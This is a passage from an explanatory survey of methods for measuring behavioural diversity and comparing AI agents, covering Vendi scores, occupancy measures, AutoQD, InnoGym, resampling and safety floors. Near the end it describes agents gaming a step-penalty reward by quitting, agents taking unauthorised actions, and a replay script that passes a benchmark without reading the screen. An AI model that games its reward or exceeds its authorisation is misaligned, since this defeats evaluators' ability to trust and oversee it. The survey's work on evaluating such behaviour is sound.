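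The remedy resembles rarefaction. *DiscoDemo* (2026), which generates demonstrations for robots to imitate, collects 24 successful runs from each source, draws 200 random subsets of 20 runs, and averages their scores. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2025) proposes a truncated Vendi score with guarantees for limited samples.

An effective number can also be mistaken for a literal count. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) calculates a Vendi score of 139.4 for a sample of long mathematical solutions and warns that this does not mean 139 strategies. The researchers turned each text into a vector by averaging the vectors of its parts, so a text that tries algebra and then geometry could have a similar vector to one that mixes the two throughout. A second diversity measure ranked the datasets in the same order, but it used the same vectors, so the agreement is not independent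 evidence.

### Order and speed

Averaging the parts of a trajectory discards their order. Suppose one robot patrols the four corners of a room clockwise and another anticlockwise. Both spend a quarter of their time in each corner, so a similarity score based on time spent in each place would be 1.

*Beyond Reward Maximization*, a 2026 poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations, introduces the Temporal Vendi Score for this. Like the ordinary Vendi Score, it uses the entropy of a similarity matrix's eigenvalues, but it bases the similarities on the order in which trajectories visit states and on the environment's structure over time. The two patrols would count as different under such a measure.

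The researchers first tested the score in simple environments where they controlled the number of solutions. They report that it ranked diversity more robustly and meaningfully than standard measures. They then showed that it scales to a continuous environment with many dimensions. The simple environments are the stronger test because the score can be checked against a known number of solutions, which a continuous task usually lacks.

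A measure that takes order into account also has to allow for differences in speed, because a step-by-step comparison would make a slow robot look different from a fast one on the same route. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026), which presents a training method for robots that follow instructions, aligns trajectories so that either can advance while the other waits, but neither can go back. A B D and A A B D then match well, because the single A in the first can pair with both A presses in the second. This tolerance is a disadvantage if hesitation is the behaviour of interest.

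### Actions or visited states

A similarity function can compare the actions that agents choose or the states they reach. Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020), in *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, argue that comparisons of actions alone are misleading. They illustrate this with pairs of policies in 5-by-5 grid worlds:

- **Random moves.** As chance has more influence on where the agent goes, two policies with opposite preferences come to behave alike. The difference between their chosen actions stays as large as ever.
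- **A doorway.** Two policies agree almost everywhere, but only one of them goes through the door to the other half of the grid. Their actions look nearly identical, although they spend their time in different places.
- **Unreachable cells.** Two policies behave identically everywhere they can go. They differ only in cells they can never reach, yet the comparison of actions counts those cells too.

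If two policies disagree in one cell out of 25, the average difference in their actions is only 4%, even if that cell is the doorway.

As an alternative, Kanervisto and colleagues borrow a method from speaker recognition. They pool the states that all the policies visited and describe the pool as a mixture of overlapping clusters. They then shift the cluster centres towards the states that one policy visited and use the shifted centres to describe that policy.

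The tests covered five control tasks, with 100 saved versions of each trained agent. With few trajectories, the method gave more stable distances than a single cluster or a neural network did. A grid of ten intervals per dimension also worked well, but it ran out of memory on BipedalWalker, which has 24 dimensions.

These results provide little evidence about action-based measures, because the researchers left them out of the main comparison as untrustworthy. They included one in a later experiment on keeping an agent's behaviour from changing too much at each update. It did best, even though they had designed the environment to resemble the doorway problem. One likely reason is that it used the largest difference in any state rather than the average, so a change at the doorway would count in full. The doorway argument is therefore an objection to averaging differences across states.

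Comparing policies by the states they visit has weaknesses too. It requires running every policy in the same environment, many times if the environment is very random. It also overlooks actions that do not change the state. Kanervisto and colleagues ask in a footnote whether an outside observer would count them at all, but such actions clearly count when an agent pays for each request to a server.

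### Occupancy measures

An occupancy measure records both. It gives the expected share of time steps at which an agent is in state s and takes action a. Some researchers discount later steps:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over all steps t

where P is the probability of being in that state and taking that action at step t.

In the lever box, let the state be the levers pressed since the last reset, ignoring immediate repeats. Without discounting, a policy that always uses A B D spends a third of its steps on each of three state-action pairs, which are pressing A at the start, B after A, and D after A B. A policy that always uses B C D shares none of these pairs, so the distance between the two policies, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences in how often they use each pair, is 1, the maximum. A policy that always uses A A B D is only 0.25 away from the A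 B D policy.

The two patrolling robots also differ in occupancy, because they leave each corner in different directions. If the state contains everything relevant and the policy does not change over time, the occupancy measure determines the policy in every state the policy reaches. The expected return is the sum of each state-action pair's reward multiplied by its occupancy.

However, an occupancy measure doesn't record the timing of individual visits or the variety within one policy. If an agent uses all three lever-box solutions equally often, its occupancy measure averages them together. Comparing occupancy measures therefore shows how much policies differ from each other, but not how much the runs of one policy differ.

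Feiden and Garcke used occupancy as a descriptor for MAP-Elites in four robot tasks with traps or dead ends. They divided the space of states and actions into regions and recorded the share of steps a single run spent in each. Occupancy was competitive with hand-designed descriptors on all four tasks. It beat the next-best general-purpose descriptor on one and matched it on the other three. These results show that occupancy helps a search escape dead ends, but not that it measures diversity accurately.

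### AutoQD

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, use occupancy measures to create descriptors automatically. Their method has four steps:

1. Convert each state and action into a long list of numbers, using randomly chosen wave functions.
2. Average these lists over a policy's trajectories, with less weight on later steps. The distance between two averages approximates the difference between the policies' occupancy measures.
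3. Compress the averages to a few numbers that capture most of the variation, giving more weight to better policies.
4. Use these numbers as descriptors in a quality-diversity search, and recalculate them from time to time as the collection grows.

The AutoQD paper compares its method with five others on six simulated robots. RegularQD uses hand-designed descriptors, while Aurora and LSTM-Aurora learn theirs with neural networks. DvD-ES and SMERL train a fixed number of policies to perform well and differ from one another.

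Each method received three scores. The QD score used the hand-designed descriptors, and the Vendi score used similarities between occupancy measures. The quality-weighted Vendi score is the Vendi score multiplied by the policies' average quality. The table compares AutoQD with the best of the other methods on each score.

| Robot | QD score (×10⁴): AutoQD / best other | Vendi score: AutoQD / best other | Quality-weighted Vendi score: AutoQD / best other |
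|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 361.43 / 182.58 (RegularQD) | 72.37 / 39.49 (RegularQD) | 60.23 / 39.35 (RegularQD) |
| HalfCheetah | 30.78 / 24.91 (RegularQD) | 5.29 / 5.80 (Aurora) | 1.35 / 2.39 (Aurora) |
| Hopper | 1.84 / 1.36 (LSTM-Aurora) | 4.50 / 3.34 (SMERL) | 1.94 / 1.81 (SMERL) |
| Swimmer | 21.31 / 11.09 (RegularQD) | 16.92 / 7.21 (LSTM-Aurora) | 6.04 / 3.82 (LSTM-Aurora) |
| Walker2d | 18.36 / 12.99 (LSTM-Aurora) | 8.40 / 10.17 (RegularQD) | 7.22 / 9.08 (RegularQD) |
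| BipedalWalker | 6.09 / 3.36 (LSTM-Aurora) | 12.17 / 5.54 (SMERL) | 5.16 / 2.11 (SMERL) |

AutoQD had the highest QD score on every robot, but on HalfCheetah it ranked first, second or fifth of the six methods, depending on which score was used. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis found that many of its HalfCheetah policies slid forward with small joint movements. These policies were varied but slow, so weighting by quality penalised them heavily.

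Oddly, AutoQD did better than RegularQD on Walker2d on the score that uses hand-designed descriptors, even though RegularQD was the method that searched for variety in those descriptors. RegularQD did better on the two scores that use occupancy, which is where AutoQD searched for variety. The Vendi results for Walker2d may just be noise, because there were only three seeds and AutoQD's average of 8.40 has a standard error of 3.2.

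Differences in population size complicate the Vendi comparison. The score tends to rise with the number of policies, which is also its upper limit, although Hedayatian and Nikolaidis consider it suitable for populations of different sizes. AutoQD can collect thousands of policies, while DvD-ES and SMERL fix the number in advance. Finding more policies is an advantage, but the scores do not show how varied the policies would be if each method contributed the same number.

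They also tested whether diversity helps when conditions change. They altered the friction or the robot's mass in BipedalWalker, took the best policy in each population, and added up its performance over the range of changes.

| Method | Vendi score | Performance under changed friction | Performance under changed mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 12.17 | 1,429.66 | 295.65 |
| SMERL | 5.54 | 496.23 | 71.38 |
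| LSTM-Aurora | 3.36 | 1,226.29 | 271.83 |
| Aurora | 2.88 | 1,309.41 | 260.60 |
| RegularQD | 1.57 | 30.27 | 12.80 |
| DvD-ES | 1.06 | 1,204.03 | 113.68 |

AutoQD had the highest Vendi score and adapted best, but among the other methods a higher score did not always go with better adaptation. DvD-ES had in effect a single policy, according to its Vendi score, yet it coped with changed friction far better than SMERL. The test uses only the best policy, so a method with one robust policy can do better than a method with several fragile ones.

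### Novelty and performance in InnoGym

A solution can also differ from what people have done before. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InnoGym*, set agents engineering and scientific problems that people have solved but could still solve better. The benchmark keeps two measures separate. For a solution s,

gain G(s) = score of s − best known score

novelty N(s) = smallest distance between s and any known solution

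A solution that breaks the task's rules gets no credit for novelty. To measure the distance between two solutions, one language model summarises the strategy of each and another rates how much the summaries differ on six criteria. The result ranges from 0 to 100.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues count a solution as a breakthrough if its gain and novelty are both high. A clearly different method that only matches the best known score is a conceptual innovation. A novel solution that performs much worse is an unsuccessful exploration.

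They tested three agent frameworks on ten of the 18 tasks, all using DeepSeek-v3.1. Each framework had three attempts per task, and the best valid one counted. No agent beat the best human solution. These results date from 2025, and stronger models have appeared since. The last two columns, calculated from the published results, cover only the three tasks on which every framework submitted a valid solution.

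| Framework | Tasks with a valid submission | Mean gain | Mean novelty | Mean gain, shared tasks | Mean novelty, shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | 7 | −24.3 | 56.6 | −16.0 | 55.6 |
| CodeAct | 6 | −41.6 | 54.9 | −19.5 | 44.4 |
| AIDE | 5 | −42.7 | 46.7 | −20.0 | 41.7 |

*InnoGym* concludes that the frameworks were about equally innovative but differed greatly in performance. This conclusion depends on which tasks the averages include. CodeAct and AIDE both submitted nearly worthless solutions to the RCIC task, each 99.67 points below the best known score. MLAB submitted no valid solution, so its average excludes RCIC. On the three tasks where every framework submitted a valid solution, they performed similarly and differed more in novelty, although three tasks are too few to rank them.

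The RCIC result supports keeping the measures separate. CodeAct's RCIC solution had a novelty of 83.33, the highest in the experiment. In a circle-packing problem, CodeAct came within 0.008 of the best known score of 2.635, but its solution had a novelty of only 25. A combined score could have hidden either fact.

Novelty differs from diversity, since an agent that submitted the same unusual solution every time would have high novelty and no diversity. Novelty also depends on how many earlier solutions the researchers collected, because adding a solution to the collection can reduce the distance to the nearest one but never increase it.

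### Whether diversity depends on the observer

All of these scores depend on someone's decision about which differences matter, so none of them measures diversity in an absolute sense. Suppose two robots have each learned two separate walks. The first can walk 1 metre north or 3 metres north, and the second can walk 2 metres north or 2 metres east. If similarity depends only on direction, the first robot has a Vendi score of 1 and the second has a score of 2. If it depends only on distance, the second robot has a score of 1 and the first has a higher score.

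The Vendi score also depends on the scale of the similarity function. A common choice is the Gaussian function exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two trajectories and σ is a width the analyst chooses. Two trajectories that are 1 unit apart have a Vendi score of 1.98 with a width of 0.5, 1.64 with a width of 1, and 1.13 with a width of 3. *DiscoDemo* sets the scale from the typical distance between trajectories across all the sources it compares. This avoids an arbitrary choice of width, but adding a very unusual source to the comparison could lower the other sources' scores.

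Lintunen objects that most methods for learning varied skills make a "hard commitment" to one notion of diversity. He shows how this choice affects the skills learned by using the Vendi score as the reward, with three different similarity functions. In a simple two-dimensional space, one function led the agent to send its skills out at different angles, another to push them apart, and the third to make some cover a wide area and others a narrow one. Each set of skills was diverse by the standard that produced it, but the experiment does not show which set would be most useful for a later task.

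The usual reply is that the choice of similarity function can at least be made explicit. A count of solutions or a hand-designed descriptor also involves a judgement about what counts as different, but with a similarity function the analyst has to write that judgement down, so other people can recalculate the score with another function. If one agent leads with every reasonable choice, the conclusion does not depend much on the observer. On HalfCheetah, where the order changed, AutoQD is more diverse in some respects and not in others.

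This reply is convincing only if the analyst chooses the functions before seeing the results. Cases with known answers also help, such as a set of copies, an untrained agent or a task with a fixed number of solutions.

The purpose of measuring diversity can sometimes determine which measure to use. When researchers want varied demonstrations for training robots, they can check which measure best predicts how well the trained robots perform. *DiscoDemo* did this with seven ways of generating demonstrations. On every task, coverage of the whole training set predicted success at least as well as the Vendi score of runs from a single starting position. The correlations are uncertain because there were only seven generators, but they offer a reason to prefer one measure over the other without relying on intuition about what diversity means.

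## Comparing agents on several measures

One agent may take fewer actions than another but repeat itself more and find fewer solutions. A fair comparison takes six steps:

1. Before running anything, choose the measures, the expected direction of each difference and the smallest difference that would matter.
2. Run every agent several times on the same tasks, with the same instructions, tools and limits.
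3. Compare the agents over all runs, then separately among successes and among failures.
4. Report the difference on each task as well as the average.
5. Calculate an interval for the average difference by resampling tasks or training seeds.
6. Allow for the number of comparisons.

### Choices to make before the runs

If analysts choose the measure, cutoff or subset after seeing the data, they are in effect running many more tests than they report. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends committing to these choices beforehand and reporting every configuration, including the unfavourable ones. In the Mastermind example, lowering the similarity threshold from 1 to 0.5 doubled the repetition rate, so an analyst who chose the threshold after seeing the data could largely determine the result.

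Researchers who predict whether a measure will rise or fall should give a reason. For example, fewer actions may mean that an agent plans better or that it has stopped checking its work, so a researcher who predicts a decrease should say which of these explanations it would support.

To claim that two agents behave alike, a developer has to specify the smallest difference that matters. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice, warn that a non-significant result does not show that there is no effect. If a developer decides that a difference of up to two actions is unimportant, they can call the agents equivalent only if the whole interval estimate for the difference lies between −2 and 2.

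Identical conditions matter because an agent's set-up can affect its score more than its model does. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran coding agents on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations. They varied the information in the instructions, whether the agent used reasoning, whether it was asked to verify its answers, the time limit and the model's size. Information had the largest effect, so a comparison of two models with different instructions could mostly measure the effect of the instructions. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between runs of the same configuration, so each agent needs several runs per task.

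In simulations, giving the agent and the environment separate random seeds also helps, as Patterson and colleagues recommend. If they share a seed, an agent with a larger neural network uses more random numbers when it starts, so the simulator may place it in a different position from the agent it is being compared with. Separate seeds give both agents the same starting positions.

### Runs with the same outcome

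Suppose two agents both take 5 actions when they succeed and 20 when they fail. If one succeeds in 80% of runs and the other in 40%, they average 8 and 14 actions per run. This difference comes entirely from their success rates, so comparing only runs with the same outcome removes it.

The lever-box agents have the same success rate, but matching by outcome still changes the picture.

| Mean consecutive repetition rate | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
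|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Successes | 0 | 0.08 |
| Failures | 1.00 | 0 |

Averaged over all runs, Agent 1 immediately repeats an action three times as often as Agent 2. In successful runs, only Agent 2 does this, because it sometimes presses A twice. Agent 1's higher average comes entirely from two failed runs, which are too few to support a general claim about how it fails.

The overall comparison is still necessary because, if repetition causes an agent to fail, looking only at failures will hide much of the damage. Agents can also succeed on different tasks, so it is best to match outcomes within each task.

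### Differences on each task

The table gives invented averages for two agents that succeed at the same six tasks.

| Task | Agent P's actions | Agent Q's actions | Difference (Q − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 2 | 14 | 12 | −2 |
| 3 | 22 | 19 | −3 |
| 4 | 35 | 33 | −2 |
| 5 | 48 | 45 | −3 |
| 6 | 60 | 84 | +24 |
| Average | 31.5 | 33.5 | +2 |

Agent Q takes more actions on average than the other agent but fewer on five of the six tasks. Someone choosing between the two needs to know what is unusual about task 6.

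Subtracting task by task also makes small differences easier to detect. Agent P alone takes anywhere from 10 to 60 actions depending on the task. That variation would hide a difference of two or three actions between agents, but it cancels out within each pair. Patterson and colleagues recommend an interval for the difference between two algorithms for the same reason. Two separate intervals can overlap even when the paired differences are clear.

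### Tasks and training seeds as the independent units

An agent that attempts 10 tasks five times each, with 40 actions per run, produces 2,000 actions. Suppose 30% of them are tests of its code. If the actions were independent, the standard error of this share would be 1.0 percentage point. But actions within a run depend on each other, and runs of the same task tend to be alike. If the share of tests has a standard deviation of 15 points across tasks, the standard error is 15/√10, or 4.7 points.

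The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. Claims about how one trained agent behaves on a certain kind of task should be analyzed by task, while claims about a training algorithm should be analyzed by training seed, because each seed produces one agent. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, notes that 200 evaluation questions are not equivalent to 200 independent training seeds.

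That study pairs the scores of two conditions by seed and uses a permutation test. If the conditions do not differ, each seed's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test tries every combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. Five seeds give 32 combinations, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, when all five differences have the same sign. Five seeds therefore cannot reach the usual 5% level in this test, however many questions each agent answers.

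*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the same principle to a rate based on 670 generated answers to 52 prompts. It calculates the interval using a sample size of 52, which makes the interval about 3.6 times as wide as one based on 670.

### Resampling tasks and then runs

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data already collected. For two agents that attempted the same tasks, it works as follows:

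1. Draw as many tasks as there were originally, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each task drawn, do the same with each agent's runs.
3. Calculate the average difference between the agents.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Resampling only the six task averages in the table above gives an interval of about −3 to 11 actions. A third of the samples omit task 6, and in all of those Agent Q appears to use fewer actions. Six tasks are too few to establish which agent takes fewer actions in general.

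In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) tested how much each level of resampling matters. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, has 387 task templates in 15 mobile apps, and each template can appear with different data, visual themes and starting screens. In a simulation based on benchmark results, they counted how often a 95% interval contained the true score.

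| Levels resampled | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|
| Runs only | 17% |
| Runs and configurations | 56% |
| Runs, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Extra runs cannot make up for too few tasks. With T tasks and R runs of each, the standard error of an average is

√(between-task variance / T + within-task variance / (T × R))

Suppose the variance is 0.09 between tasks and 0.12 between runs of the same task. Ten tasks with five runs each give a standard error of 0.107. Increasing the runs to 50 per task lowers it only to 0.096, while increasing the tasks to 50, with five runs each, lowers it to 0.048.

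Some evaluators resample tasks but keep all the runs of each task together, as *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) does for its main comparisons. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two-stage version, which also resamples the runs within each task, as more conservative. One reason is that the task averages already contain some run-to-run noise, and resampling the runs adds it again.

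Resampling tasks is appropriate only if the tasks represent a wider set. D'Oro and colleagues chose the 15 apps deliberately, so they never resample them. Likewise, a company that needs an agent for exactly six procedures can treat those procedures as fixed and resample only the runs.

The bootstrap fails for a single task when every run has the same outcome, because every new sample is then identical. In that case, D'Oro and colleagues use the Wilson interval, a formula for proportions that accounts for small samples. For three successes in three runs, the interval extends from 44% to 100%.

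### The cost of many measures

If two agents are identical, comparing them on 12 independent statistics at the 5% level gives a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, and comparing them on 20 gives about a 64% chance. The true chance is usually lower because behavioural statistics are rarely independent. Long runs, for example, tend to have more repetition and higher costs. Checking the data repeatedly also causes false alarms. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, researchers who checked the data up to 100 times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05 found a nonexistent effect in 37.6% of studies.

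Three corrections are common. Bonferroni's divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, relaxing the limit after each one that passes and stopping at the first that fails. Both keep the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and counts that one and all smaller ones as significant. The table applies all three corrections to five invented p-values.

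| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Differences accepted | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Stricter limits make real differences harder to detect. *Probe with Participation Trophies* groups its 290 tests into seven families and applies Holm's correction within each. The largest family has 150 tests, so its smallest p-value has to be below 0.00033 to count as significant. The permutation test described above would need at least 13 seeds to produce a p-value that low. The paper also reports that these analyses were chosen after the results had been inspected, and correcting for the listed tests can't account for that choice.

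It is often better to name one or two main measures in advance, test only those, and present the rest as descriptive results that new runs would need to confirm.

### Profiles, unbeaten agents and composite scores

A profile reports every measure separately. A second approach removes an agent if another agent does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. A third combines the measures into a single composite score. The table adds a fourth agent and an invented violation rate to the three agents from the earlier step-penalty example. Its composite score is the success rate minus 0.002 per step.

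| Agent | Success rate | Mean steps | Runs with a rule violation | Composite | Beaten by another agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40 | 2% | 0.82 | No |
| 2 | 84% | 30 | 0% | 0.78 | No |
| 3 | 80% | 15 | 0% | 0.77 | No |
| 4 | 82% | 35 | 1% | 0.75 | Yes, by the 84% agent |

Removing beaten agents needs no weights, and it keeps the 84% agent, which no step penalty would rank first. But it becomes useless with many measures, because it removes almost no agents. If ten agents differ at random on two unrelated measures, about three remain on average. With four measures, about seven remain, and with twelve, all ten nearly always remain. Small chance differences can also keep an agent in the set.

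Rabanser and colleagues publish both a profile of twelve metrics and a composite. Their overall reliability score is

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency averages the scores for outcomes, trajectories and resources. Predictability measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Robustness is the average share of its usual accuracy that an agent keeps when tools fail, when interfaces change, and when someone rewords the instructions.

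Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in this score over 24 months of model releases. The profile is more informative, showing that models' confidence had become noticeably more accurate while the consistency of their outcomes had improved little. Most models handled tool failures well, but many still did worse when the instructions were reworded.

The composite reliability score deliberately excludes accuracy, so an agent that solves only 2 of 100 tasks can still score a perfect 1. This happens if it solves the same two tasks every time, even under every disturbance, fails the other 98 in the same way each time, and always predicts correctly which tasks it will solve. The score therefore needs to appear beside the success rate.

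Safety is a fourth dimension, which Rabanser and colleagues leave out of the average:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of tasks has a safety score of 0.99. In an average of four dimensions, this would lower its score by only 0.0025 compared with a perfectly safe agent. Rabanser and colleagues argue that averaging hides such rare disasters, and they treat any deterioration in safety as a violation of a hard constraint.

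*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for banks and insurers. Evaluators set minimum results, called floors, before the runs. An agent that fails a safety floor receives no profile, however high its average performance. In the table, a floor that allows violations in at most 1% of runs would exclude the 90% agent, which has the best composite score.

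Hsu and colleagues keep the remaining measures separate. They do need a single figure for how well evidence supports the claims about an agent. For this they use the lowest level among four categories instead of the average, so strong evidence in one category cannot compensate for weak evidence in another.

The proposal is a working draft. Floors also have a drawback, because two agents with nearly equal scores can land on opposite sides of a floor by chance, so that one passes and the other fails. An evaluator can require the whole interval to lie above the floor, but this takes many runs. To show with 95% confidence that an agent commits violations in fewer than 1% of runs, the evaluator would need about 300 independent runs without a single violation.

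### Rare harmful actions

Suppose evaluators examine 122 runs and find 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. A single rate would lose much of this information.

The agent took an unauthorised action in 8.2% of runs, with a 95% Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4% if the runs are independent. It averaged 0.16 such actions per run, which could suggest that almost twice as many runs were affected.

**Concentration.** The ten affected runs had 19 unauthorised actions, an average of 1.9 each. That average is consistent with nine runs having one each and the tenth having ten, or with nine having two each and the tenth having one. In the first case, a single run accounts for most of the actions, and stopping that run after its first violation would have prevented nine of the 19. If all ten runs came from one task, something about that task may be the cause.

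Average severity can hide an agent's worst action, so that action deserves a separate description. Suppose two agents each have ten affected runs. Nine of the first agent's runs contain only low-severity actions and one contains a high-severity action, while all ten of the second agent's runs are of medium severity. The first agent's average severity is 0.325, and Rabanser and colleagues' formula gives it a safety score of 0.973. The second agent scores lower, at 0.959, but an evaluator worried about a deleted database might still prefer it.

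Finding no violations would not prove the agent safe either. If 122 independent runs had none, the true violation rate could still be as high as 2.4% at the same level of confidence.

Rare failures also affect comparisons of training algorithms. On one simple control task, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of DQN's training runs went very badly. A researcher who trains ten agents has about a 60% chance of seeing none of these failures. Some researchers report the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the results. This average varies less when there are few training runs, but it would discard any of these failures that did occur.

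### Whether behaviour predicts success

A real difference in behaviour may not affect anything a user cares about. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested whether the actions to which language models assign high probability predict how often the models succeed.

They started with 500 recorded trajectories that two models had produced in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. For each of the 10,388 actions, they gave 100 open-weight models the history up to that point and calculated the log probability each model assigned to the action. None of the 100 models had to act for this step.

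They then subtracted each model's average log-probability from its individual log-probabilities. Suppose three recorded actions have log-probabilities of −0.1, −2.0 and −0.3 under one model and −1.1, −3.0 and −1.3 under another. The averages are −0.8 and −1.8, and subtracting them leaves 0.7, −1.2 and 0.5 in both cases. The models therefore occupy the same position on the map, because the recorded actions have the same probabilities relative to one another, although the second model gives each of them a lower probability.

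Fujikawa and colleagues predicted a model's success rate from the measured success rates of the other 99 models. One method takes the nearest models on the map and averages their success rates, and another fits a regression to the map coordinates. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual success rates over 50 tasks in each environment.

| Environment | Model size | Nearest models on the map | Regression on the map |
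|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| MiniWoB++ (simple web pages) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

In ALFWorld, the typical error was 9 percentage points. This is fairly close to the best possible, because a success rate measured on 50 tasks can have a standard error of up to 7 points. The other 99 models often include close relatives of the model being predicted, but the average success rate of a model's family was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.46.

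The map was built from ALFWorld, and its advantage shrinks or disappears elsewhere. On MiniWoB++, size alone was the better predictor. Averaged over all four environments, the correlation was 0.83 for the map combined with size and 0.74 for size alone.

Models near each other on the map also acted alike when Fujikawa and colleagues ran them. In ALFWorld, the edit distance from a model to its five nearest neighbours on the map was 0.88 standard deviations lower than to the remaining models. For five models with similar success rates, the gap was 0.65, so the map contains information about behaviour that success rates do not. Most of the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for success rate and model size, but in the other environments the adjusted effect was weak and sometimes vanished.

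These behavioural comparisons use one run per task, and Fujikawa and colleagues did not check how much a single model varies between runs. Like other measures based on fixed observations, the map may cover situations that a model never reaches. It can place only models whose developers give access to these probabilities, which excludes many commercial ones.

The study shows that the map can forecast success, not that changing a model's position would improve it.

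### When a measure becomes a target

A statistic that describes an agent well can stop doing so once developers train the agent to improve that statistic. Penalizing each action is a simple example. Suppose the lever box has a button that ends the run without a penalty, every other press incurs a fixed penalty, and opening the door still earns a reward of 1. An agent that presses at random opens the door in about 20% of runs and makes 9.1 presses on average. The table gives the expected return of three policies.

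| Penalty per press | Random pressing | Always A B D | Quitting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 0.05 | −0.26 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.40 | −3.46 | −0.20 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.40 per action, even the shortest solution incurs 1.20 in penalties for a reward of 1, so the best policy is to quit. In general, if a policy succeeds with probability p and takes n actions on average, quitting is better when the penalty is larger than p/n.

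The middle row shows a less obvious danger. Always pressing A B D is by far the best policy, but an untrained agent presses at random and loses 0.26 per run, so it can improve immediately by quitting. If it learns to quit before it has found a solution often enough, it may never learn to open the door.

The quitting agent scores very well on several behavioural measures because it takes no actions that could be repeated or could break a rule, and it behaves identically every time. Requiring a minimum success rate across runs would reveal that it fails at the task.

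Success rate and repeatability are not always enough to compare agents. D'Oro and colleagues wrote a script that replays recorded successes without reading the screen, so it issues the same commands every time. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the script succeeded in 71.1% of tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model that produced the recordings. When they varied the data, appearance and starting screen in DigiWorld, the script's success rate was 6.9%, compared with 45.7% for the model.

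Human oversight can degrade in the same way. Hsu and colleagues describe agents that need a person's approval for each important action. A bank that records only whether someone approved could report perfect compliance while its staff click "approve" without reading. Hsu and colleagues suggest also measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. But reviewers could learn to wait a few seconds before clicking, so the stronger test, which the paper also suggests, is to insert incorrect proposals, block them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch.
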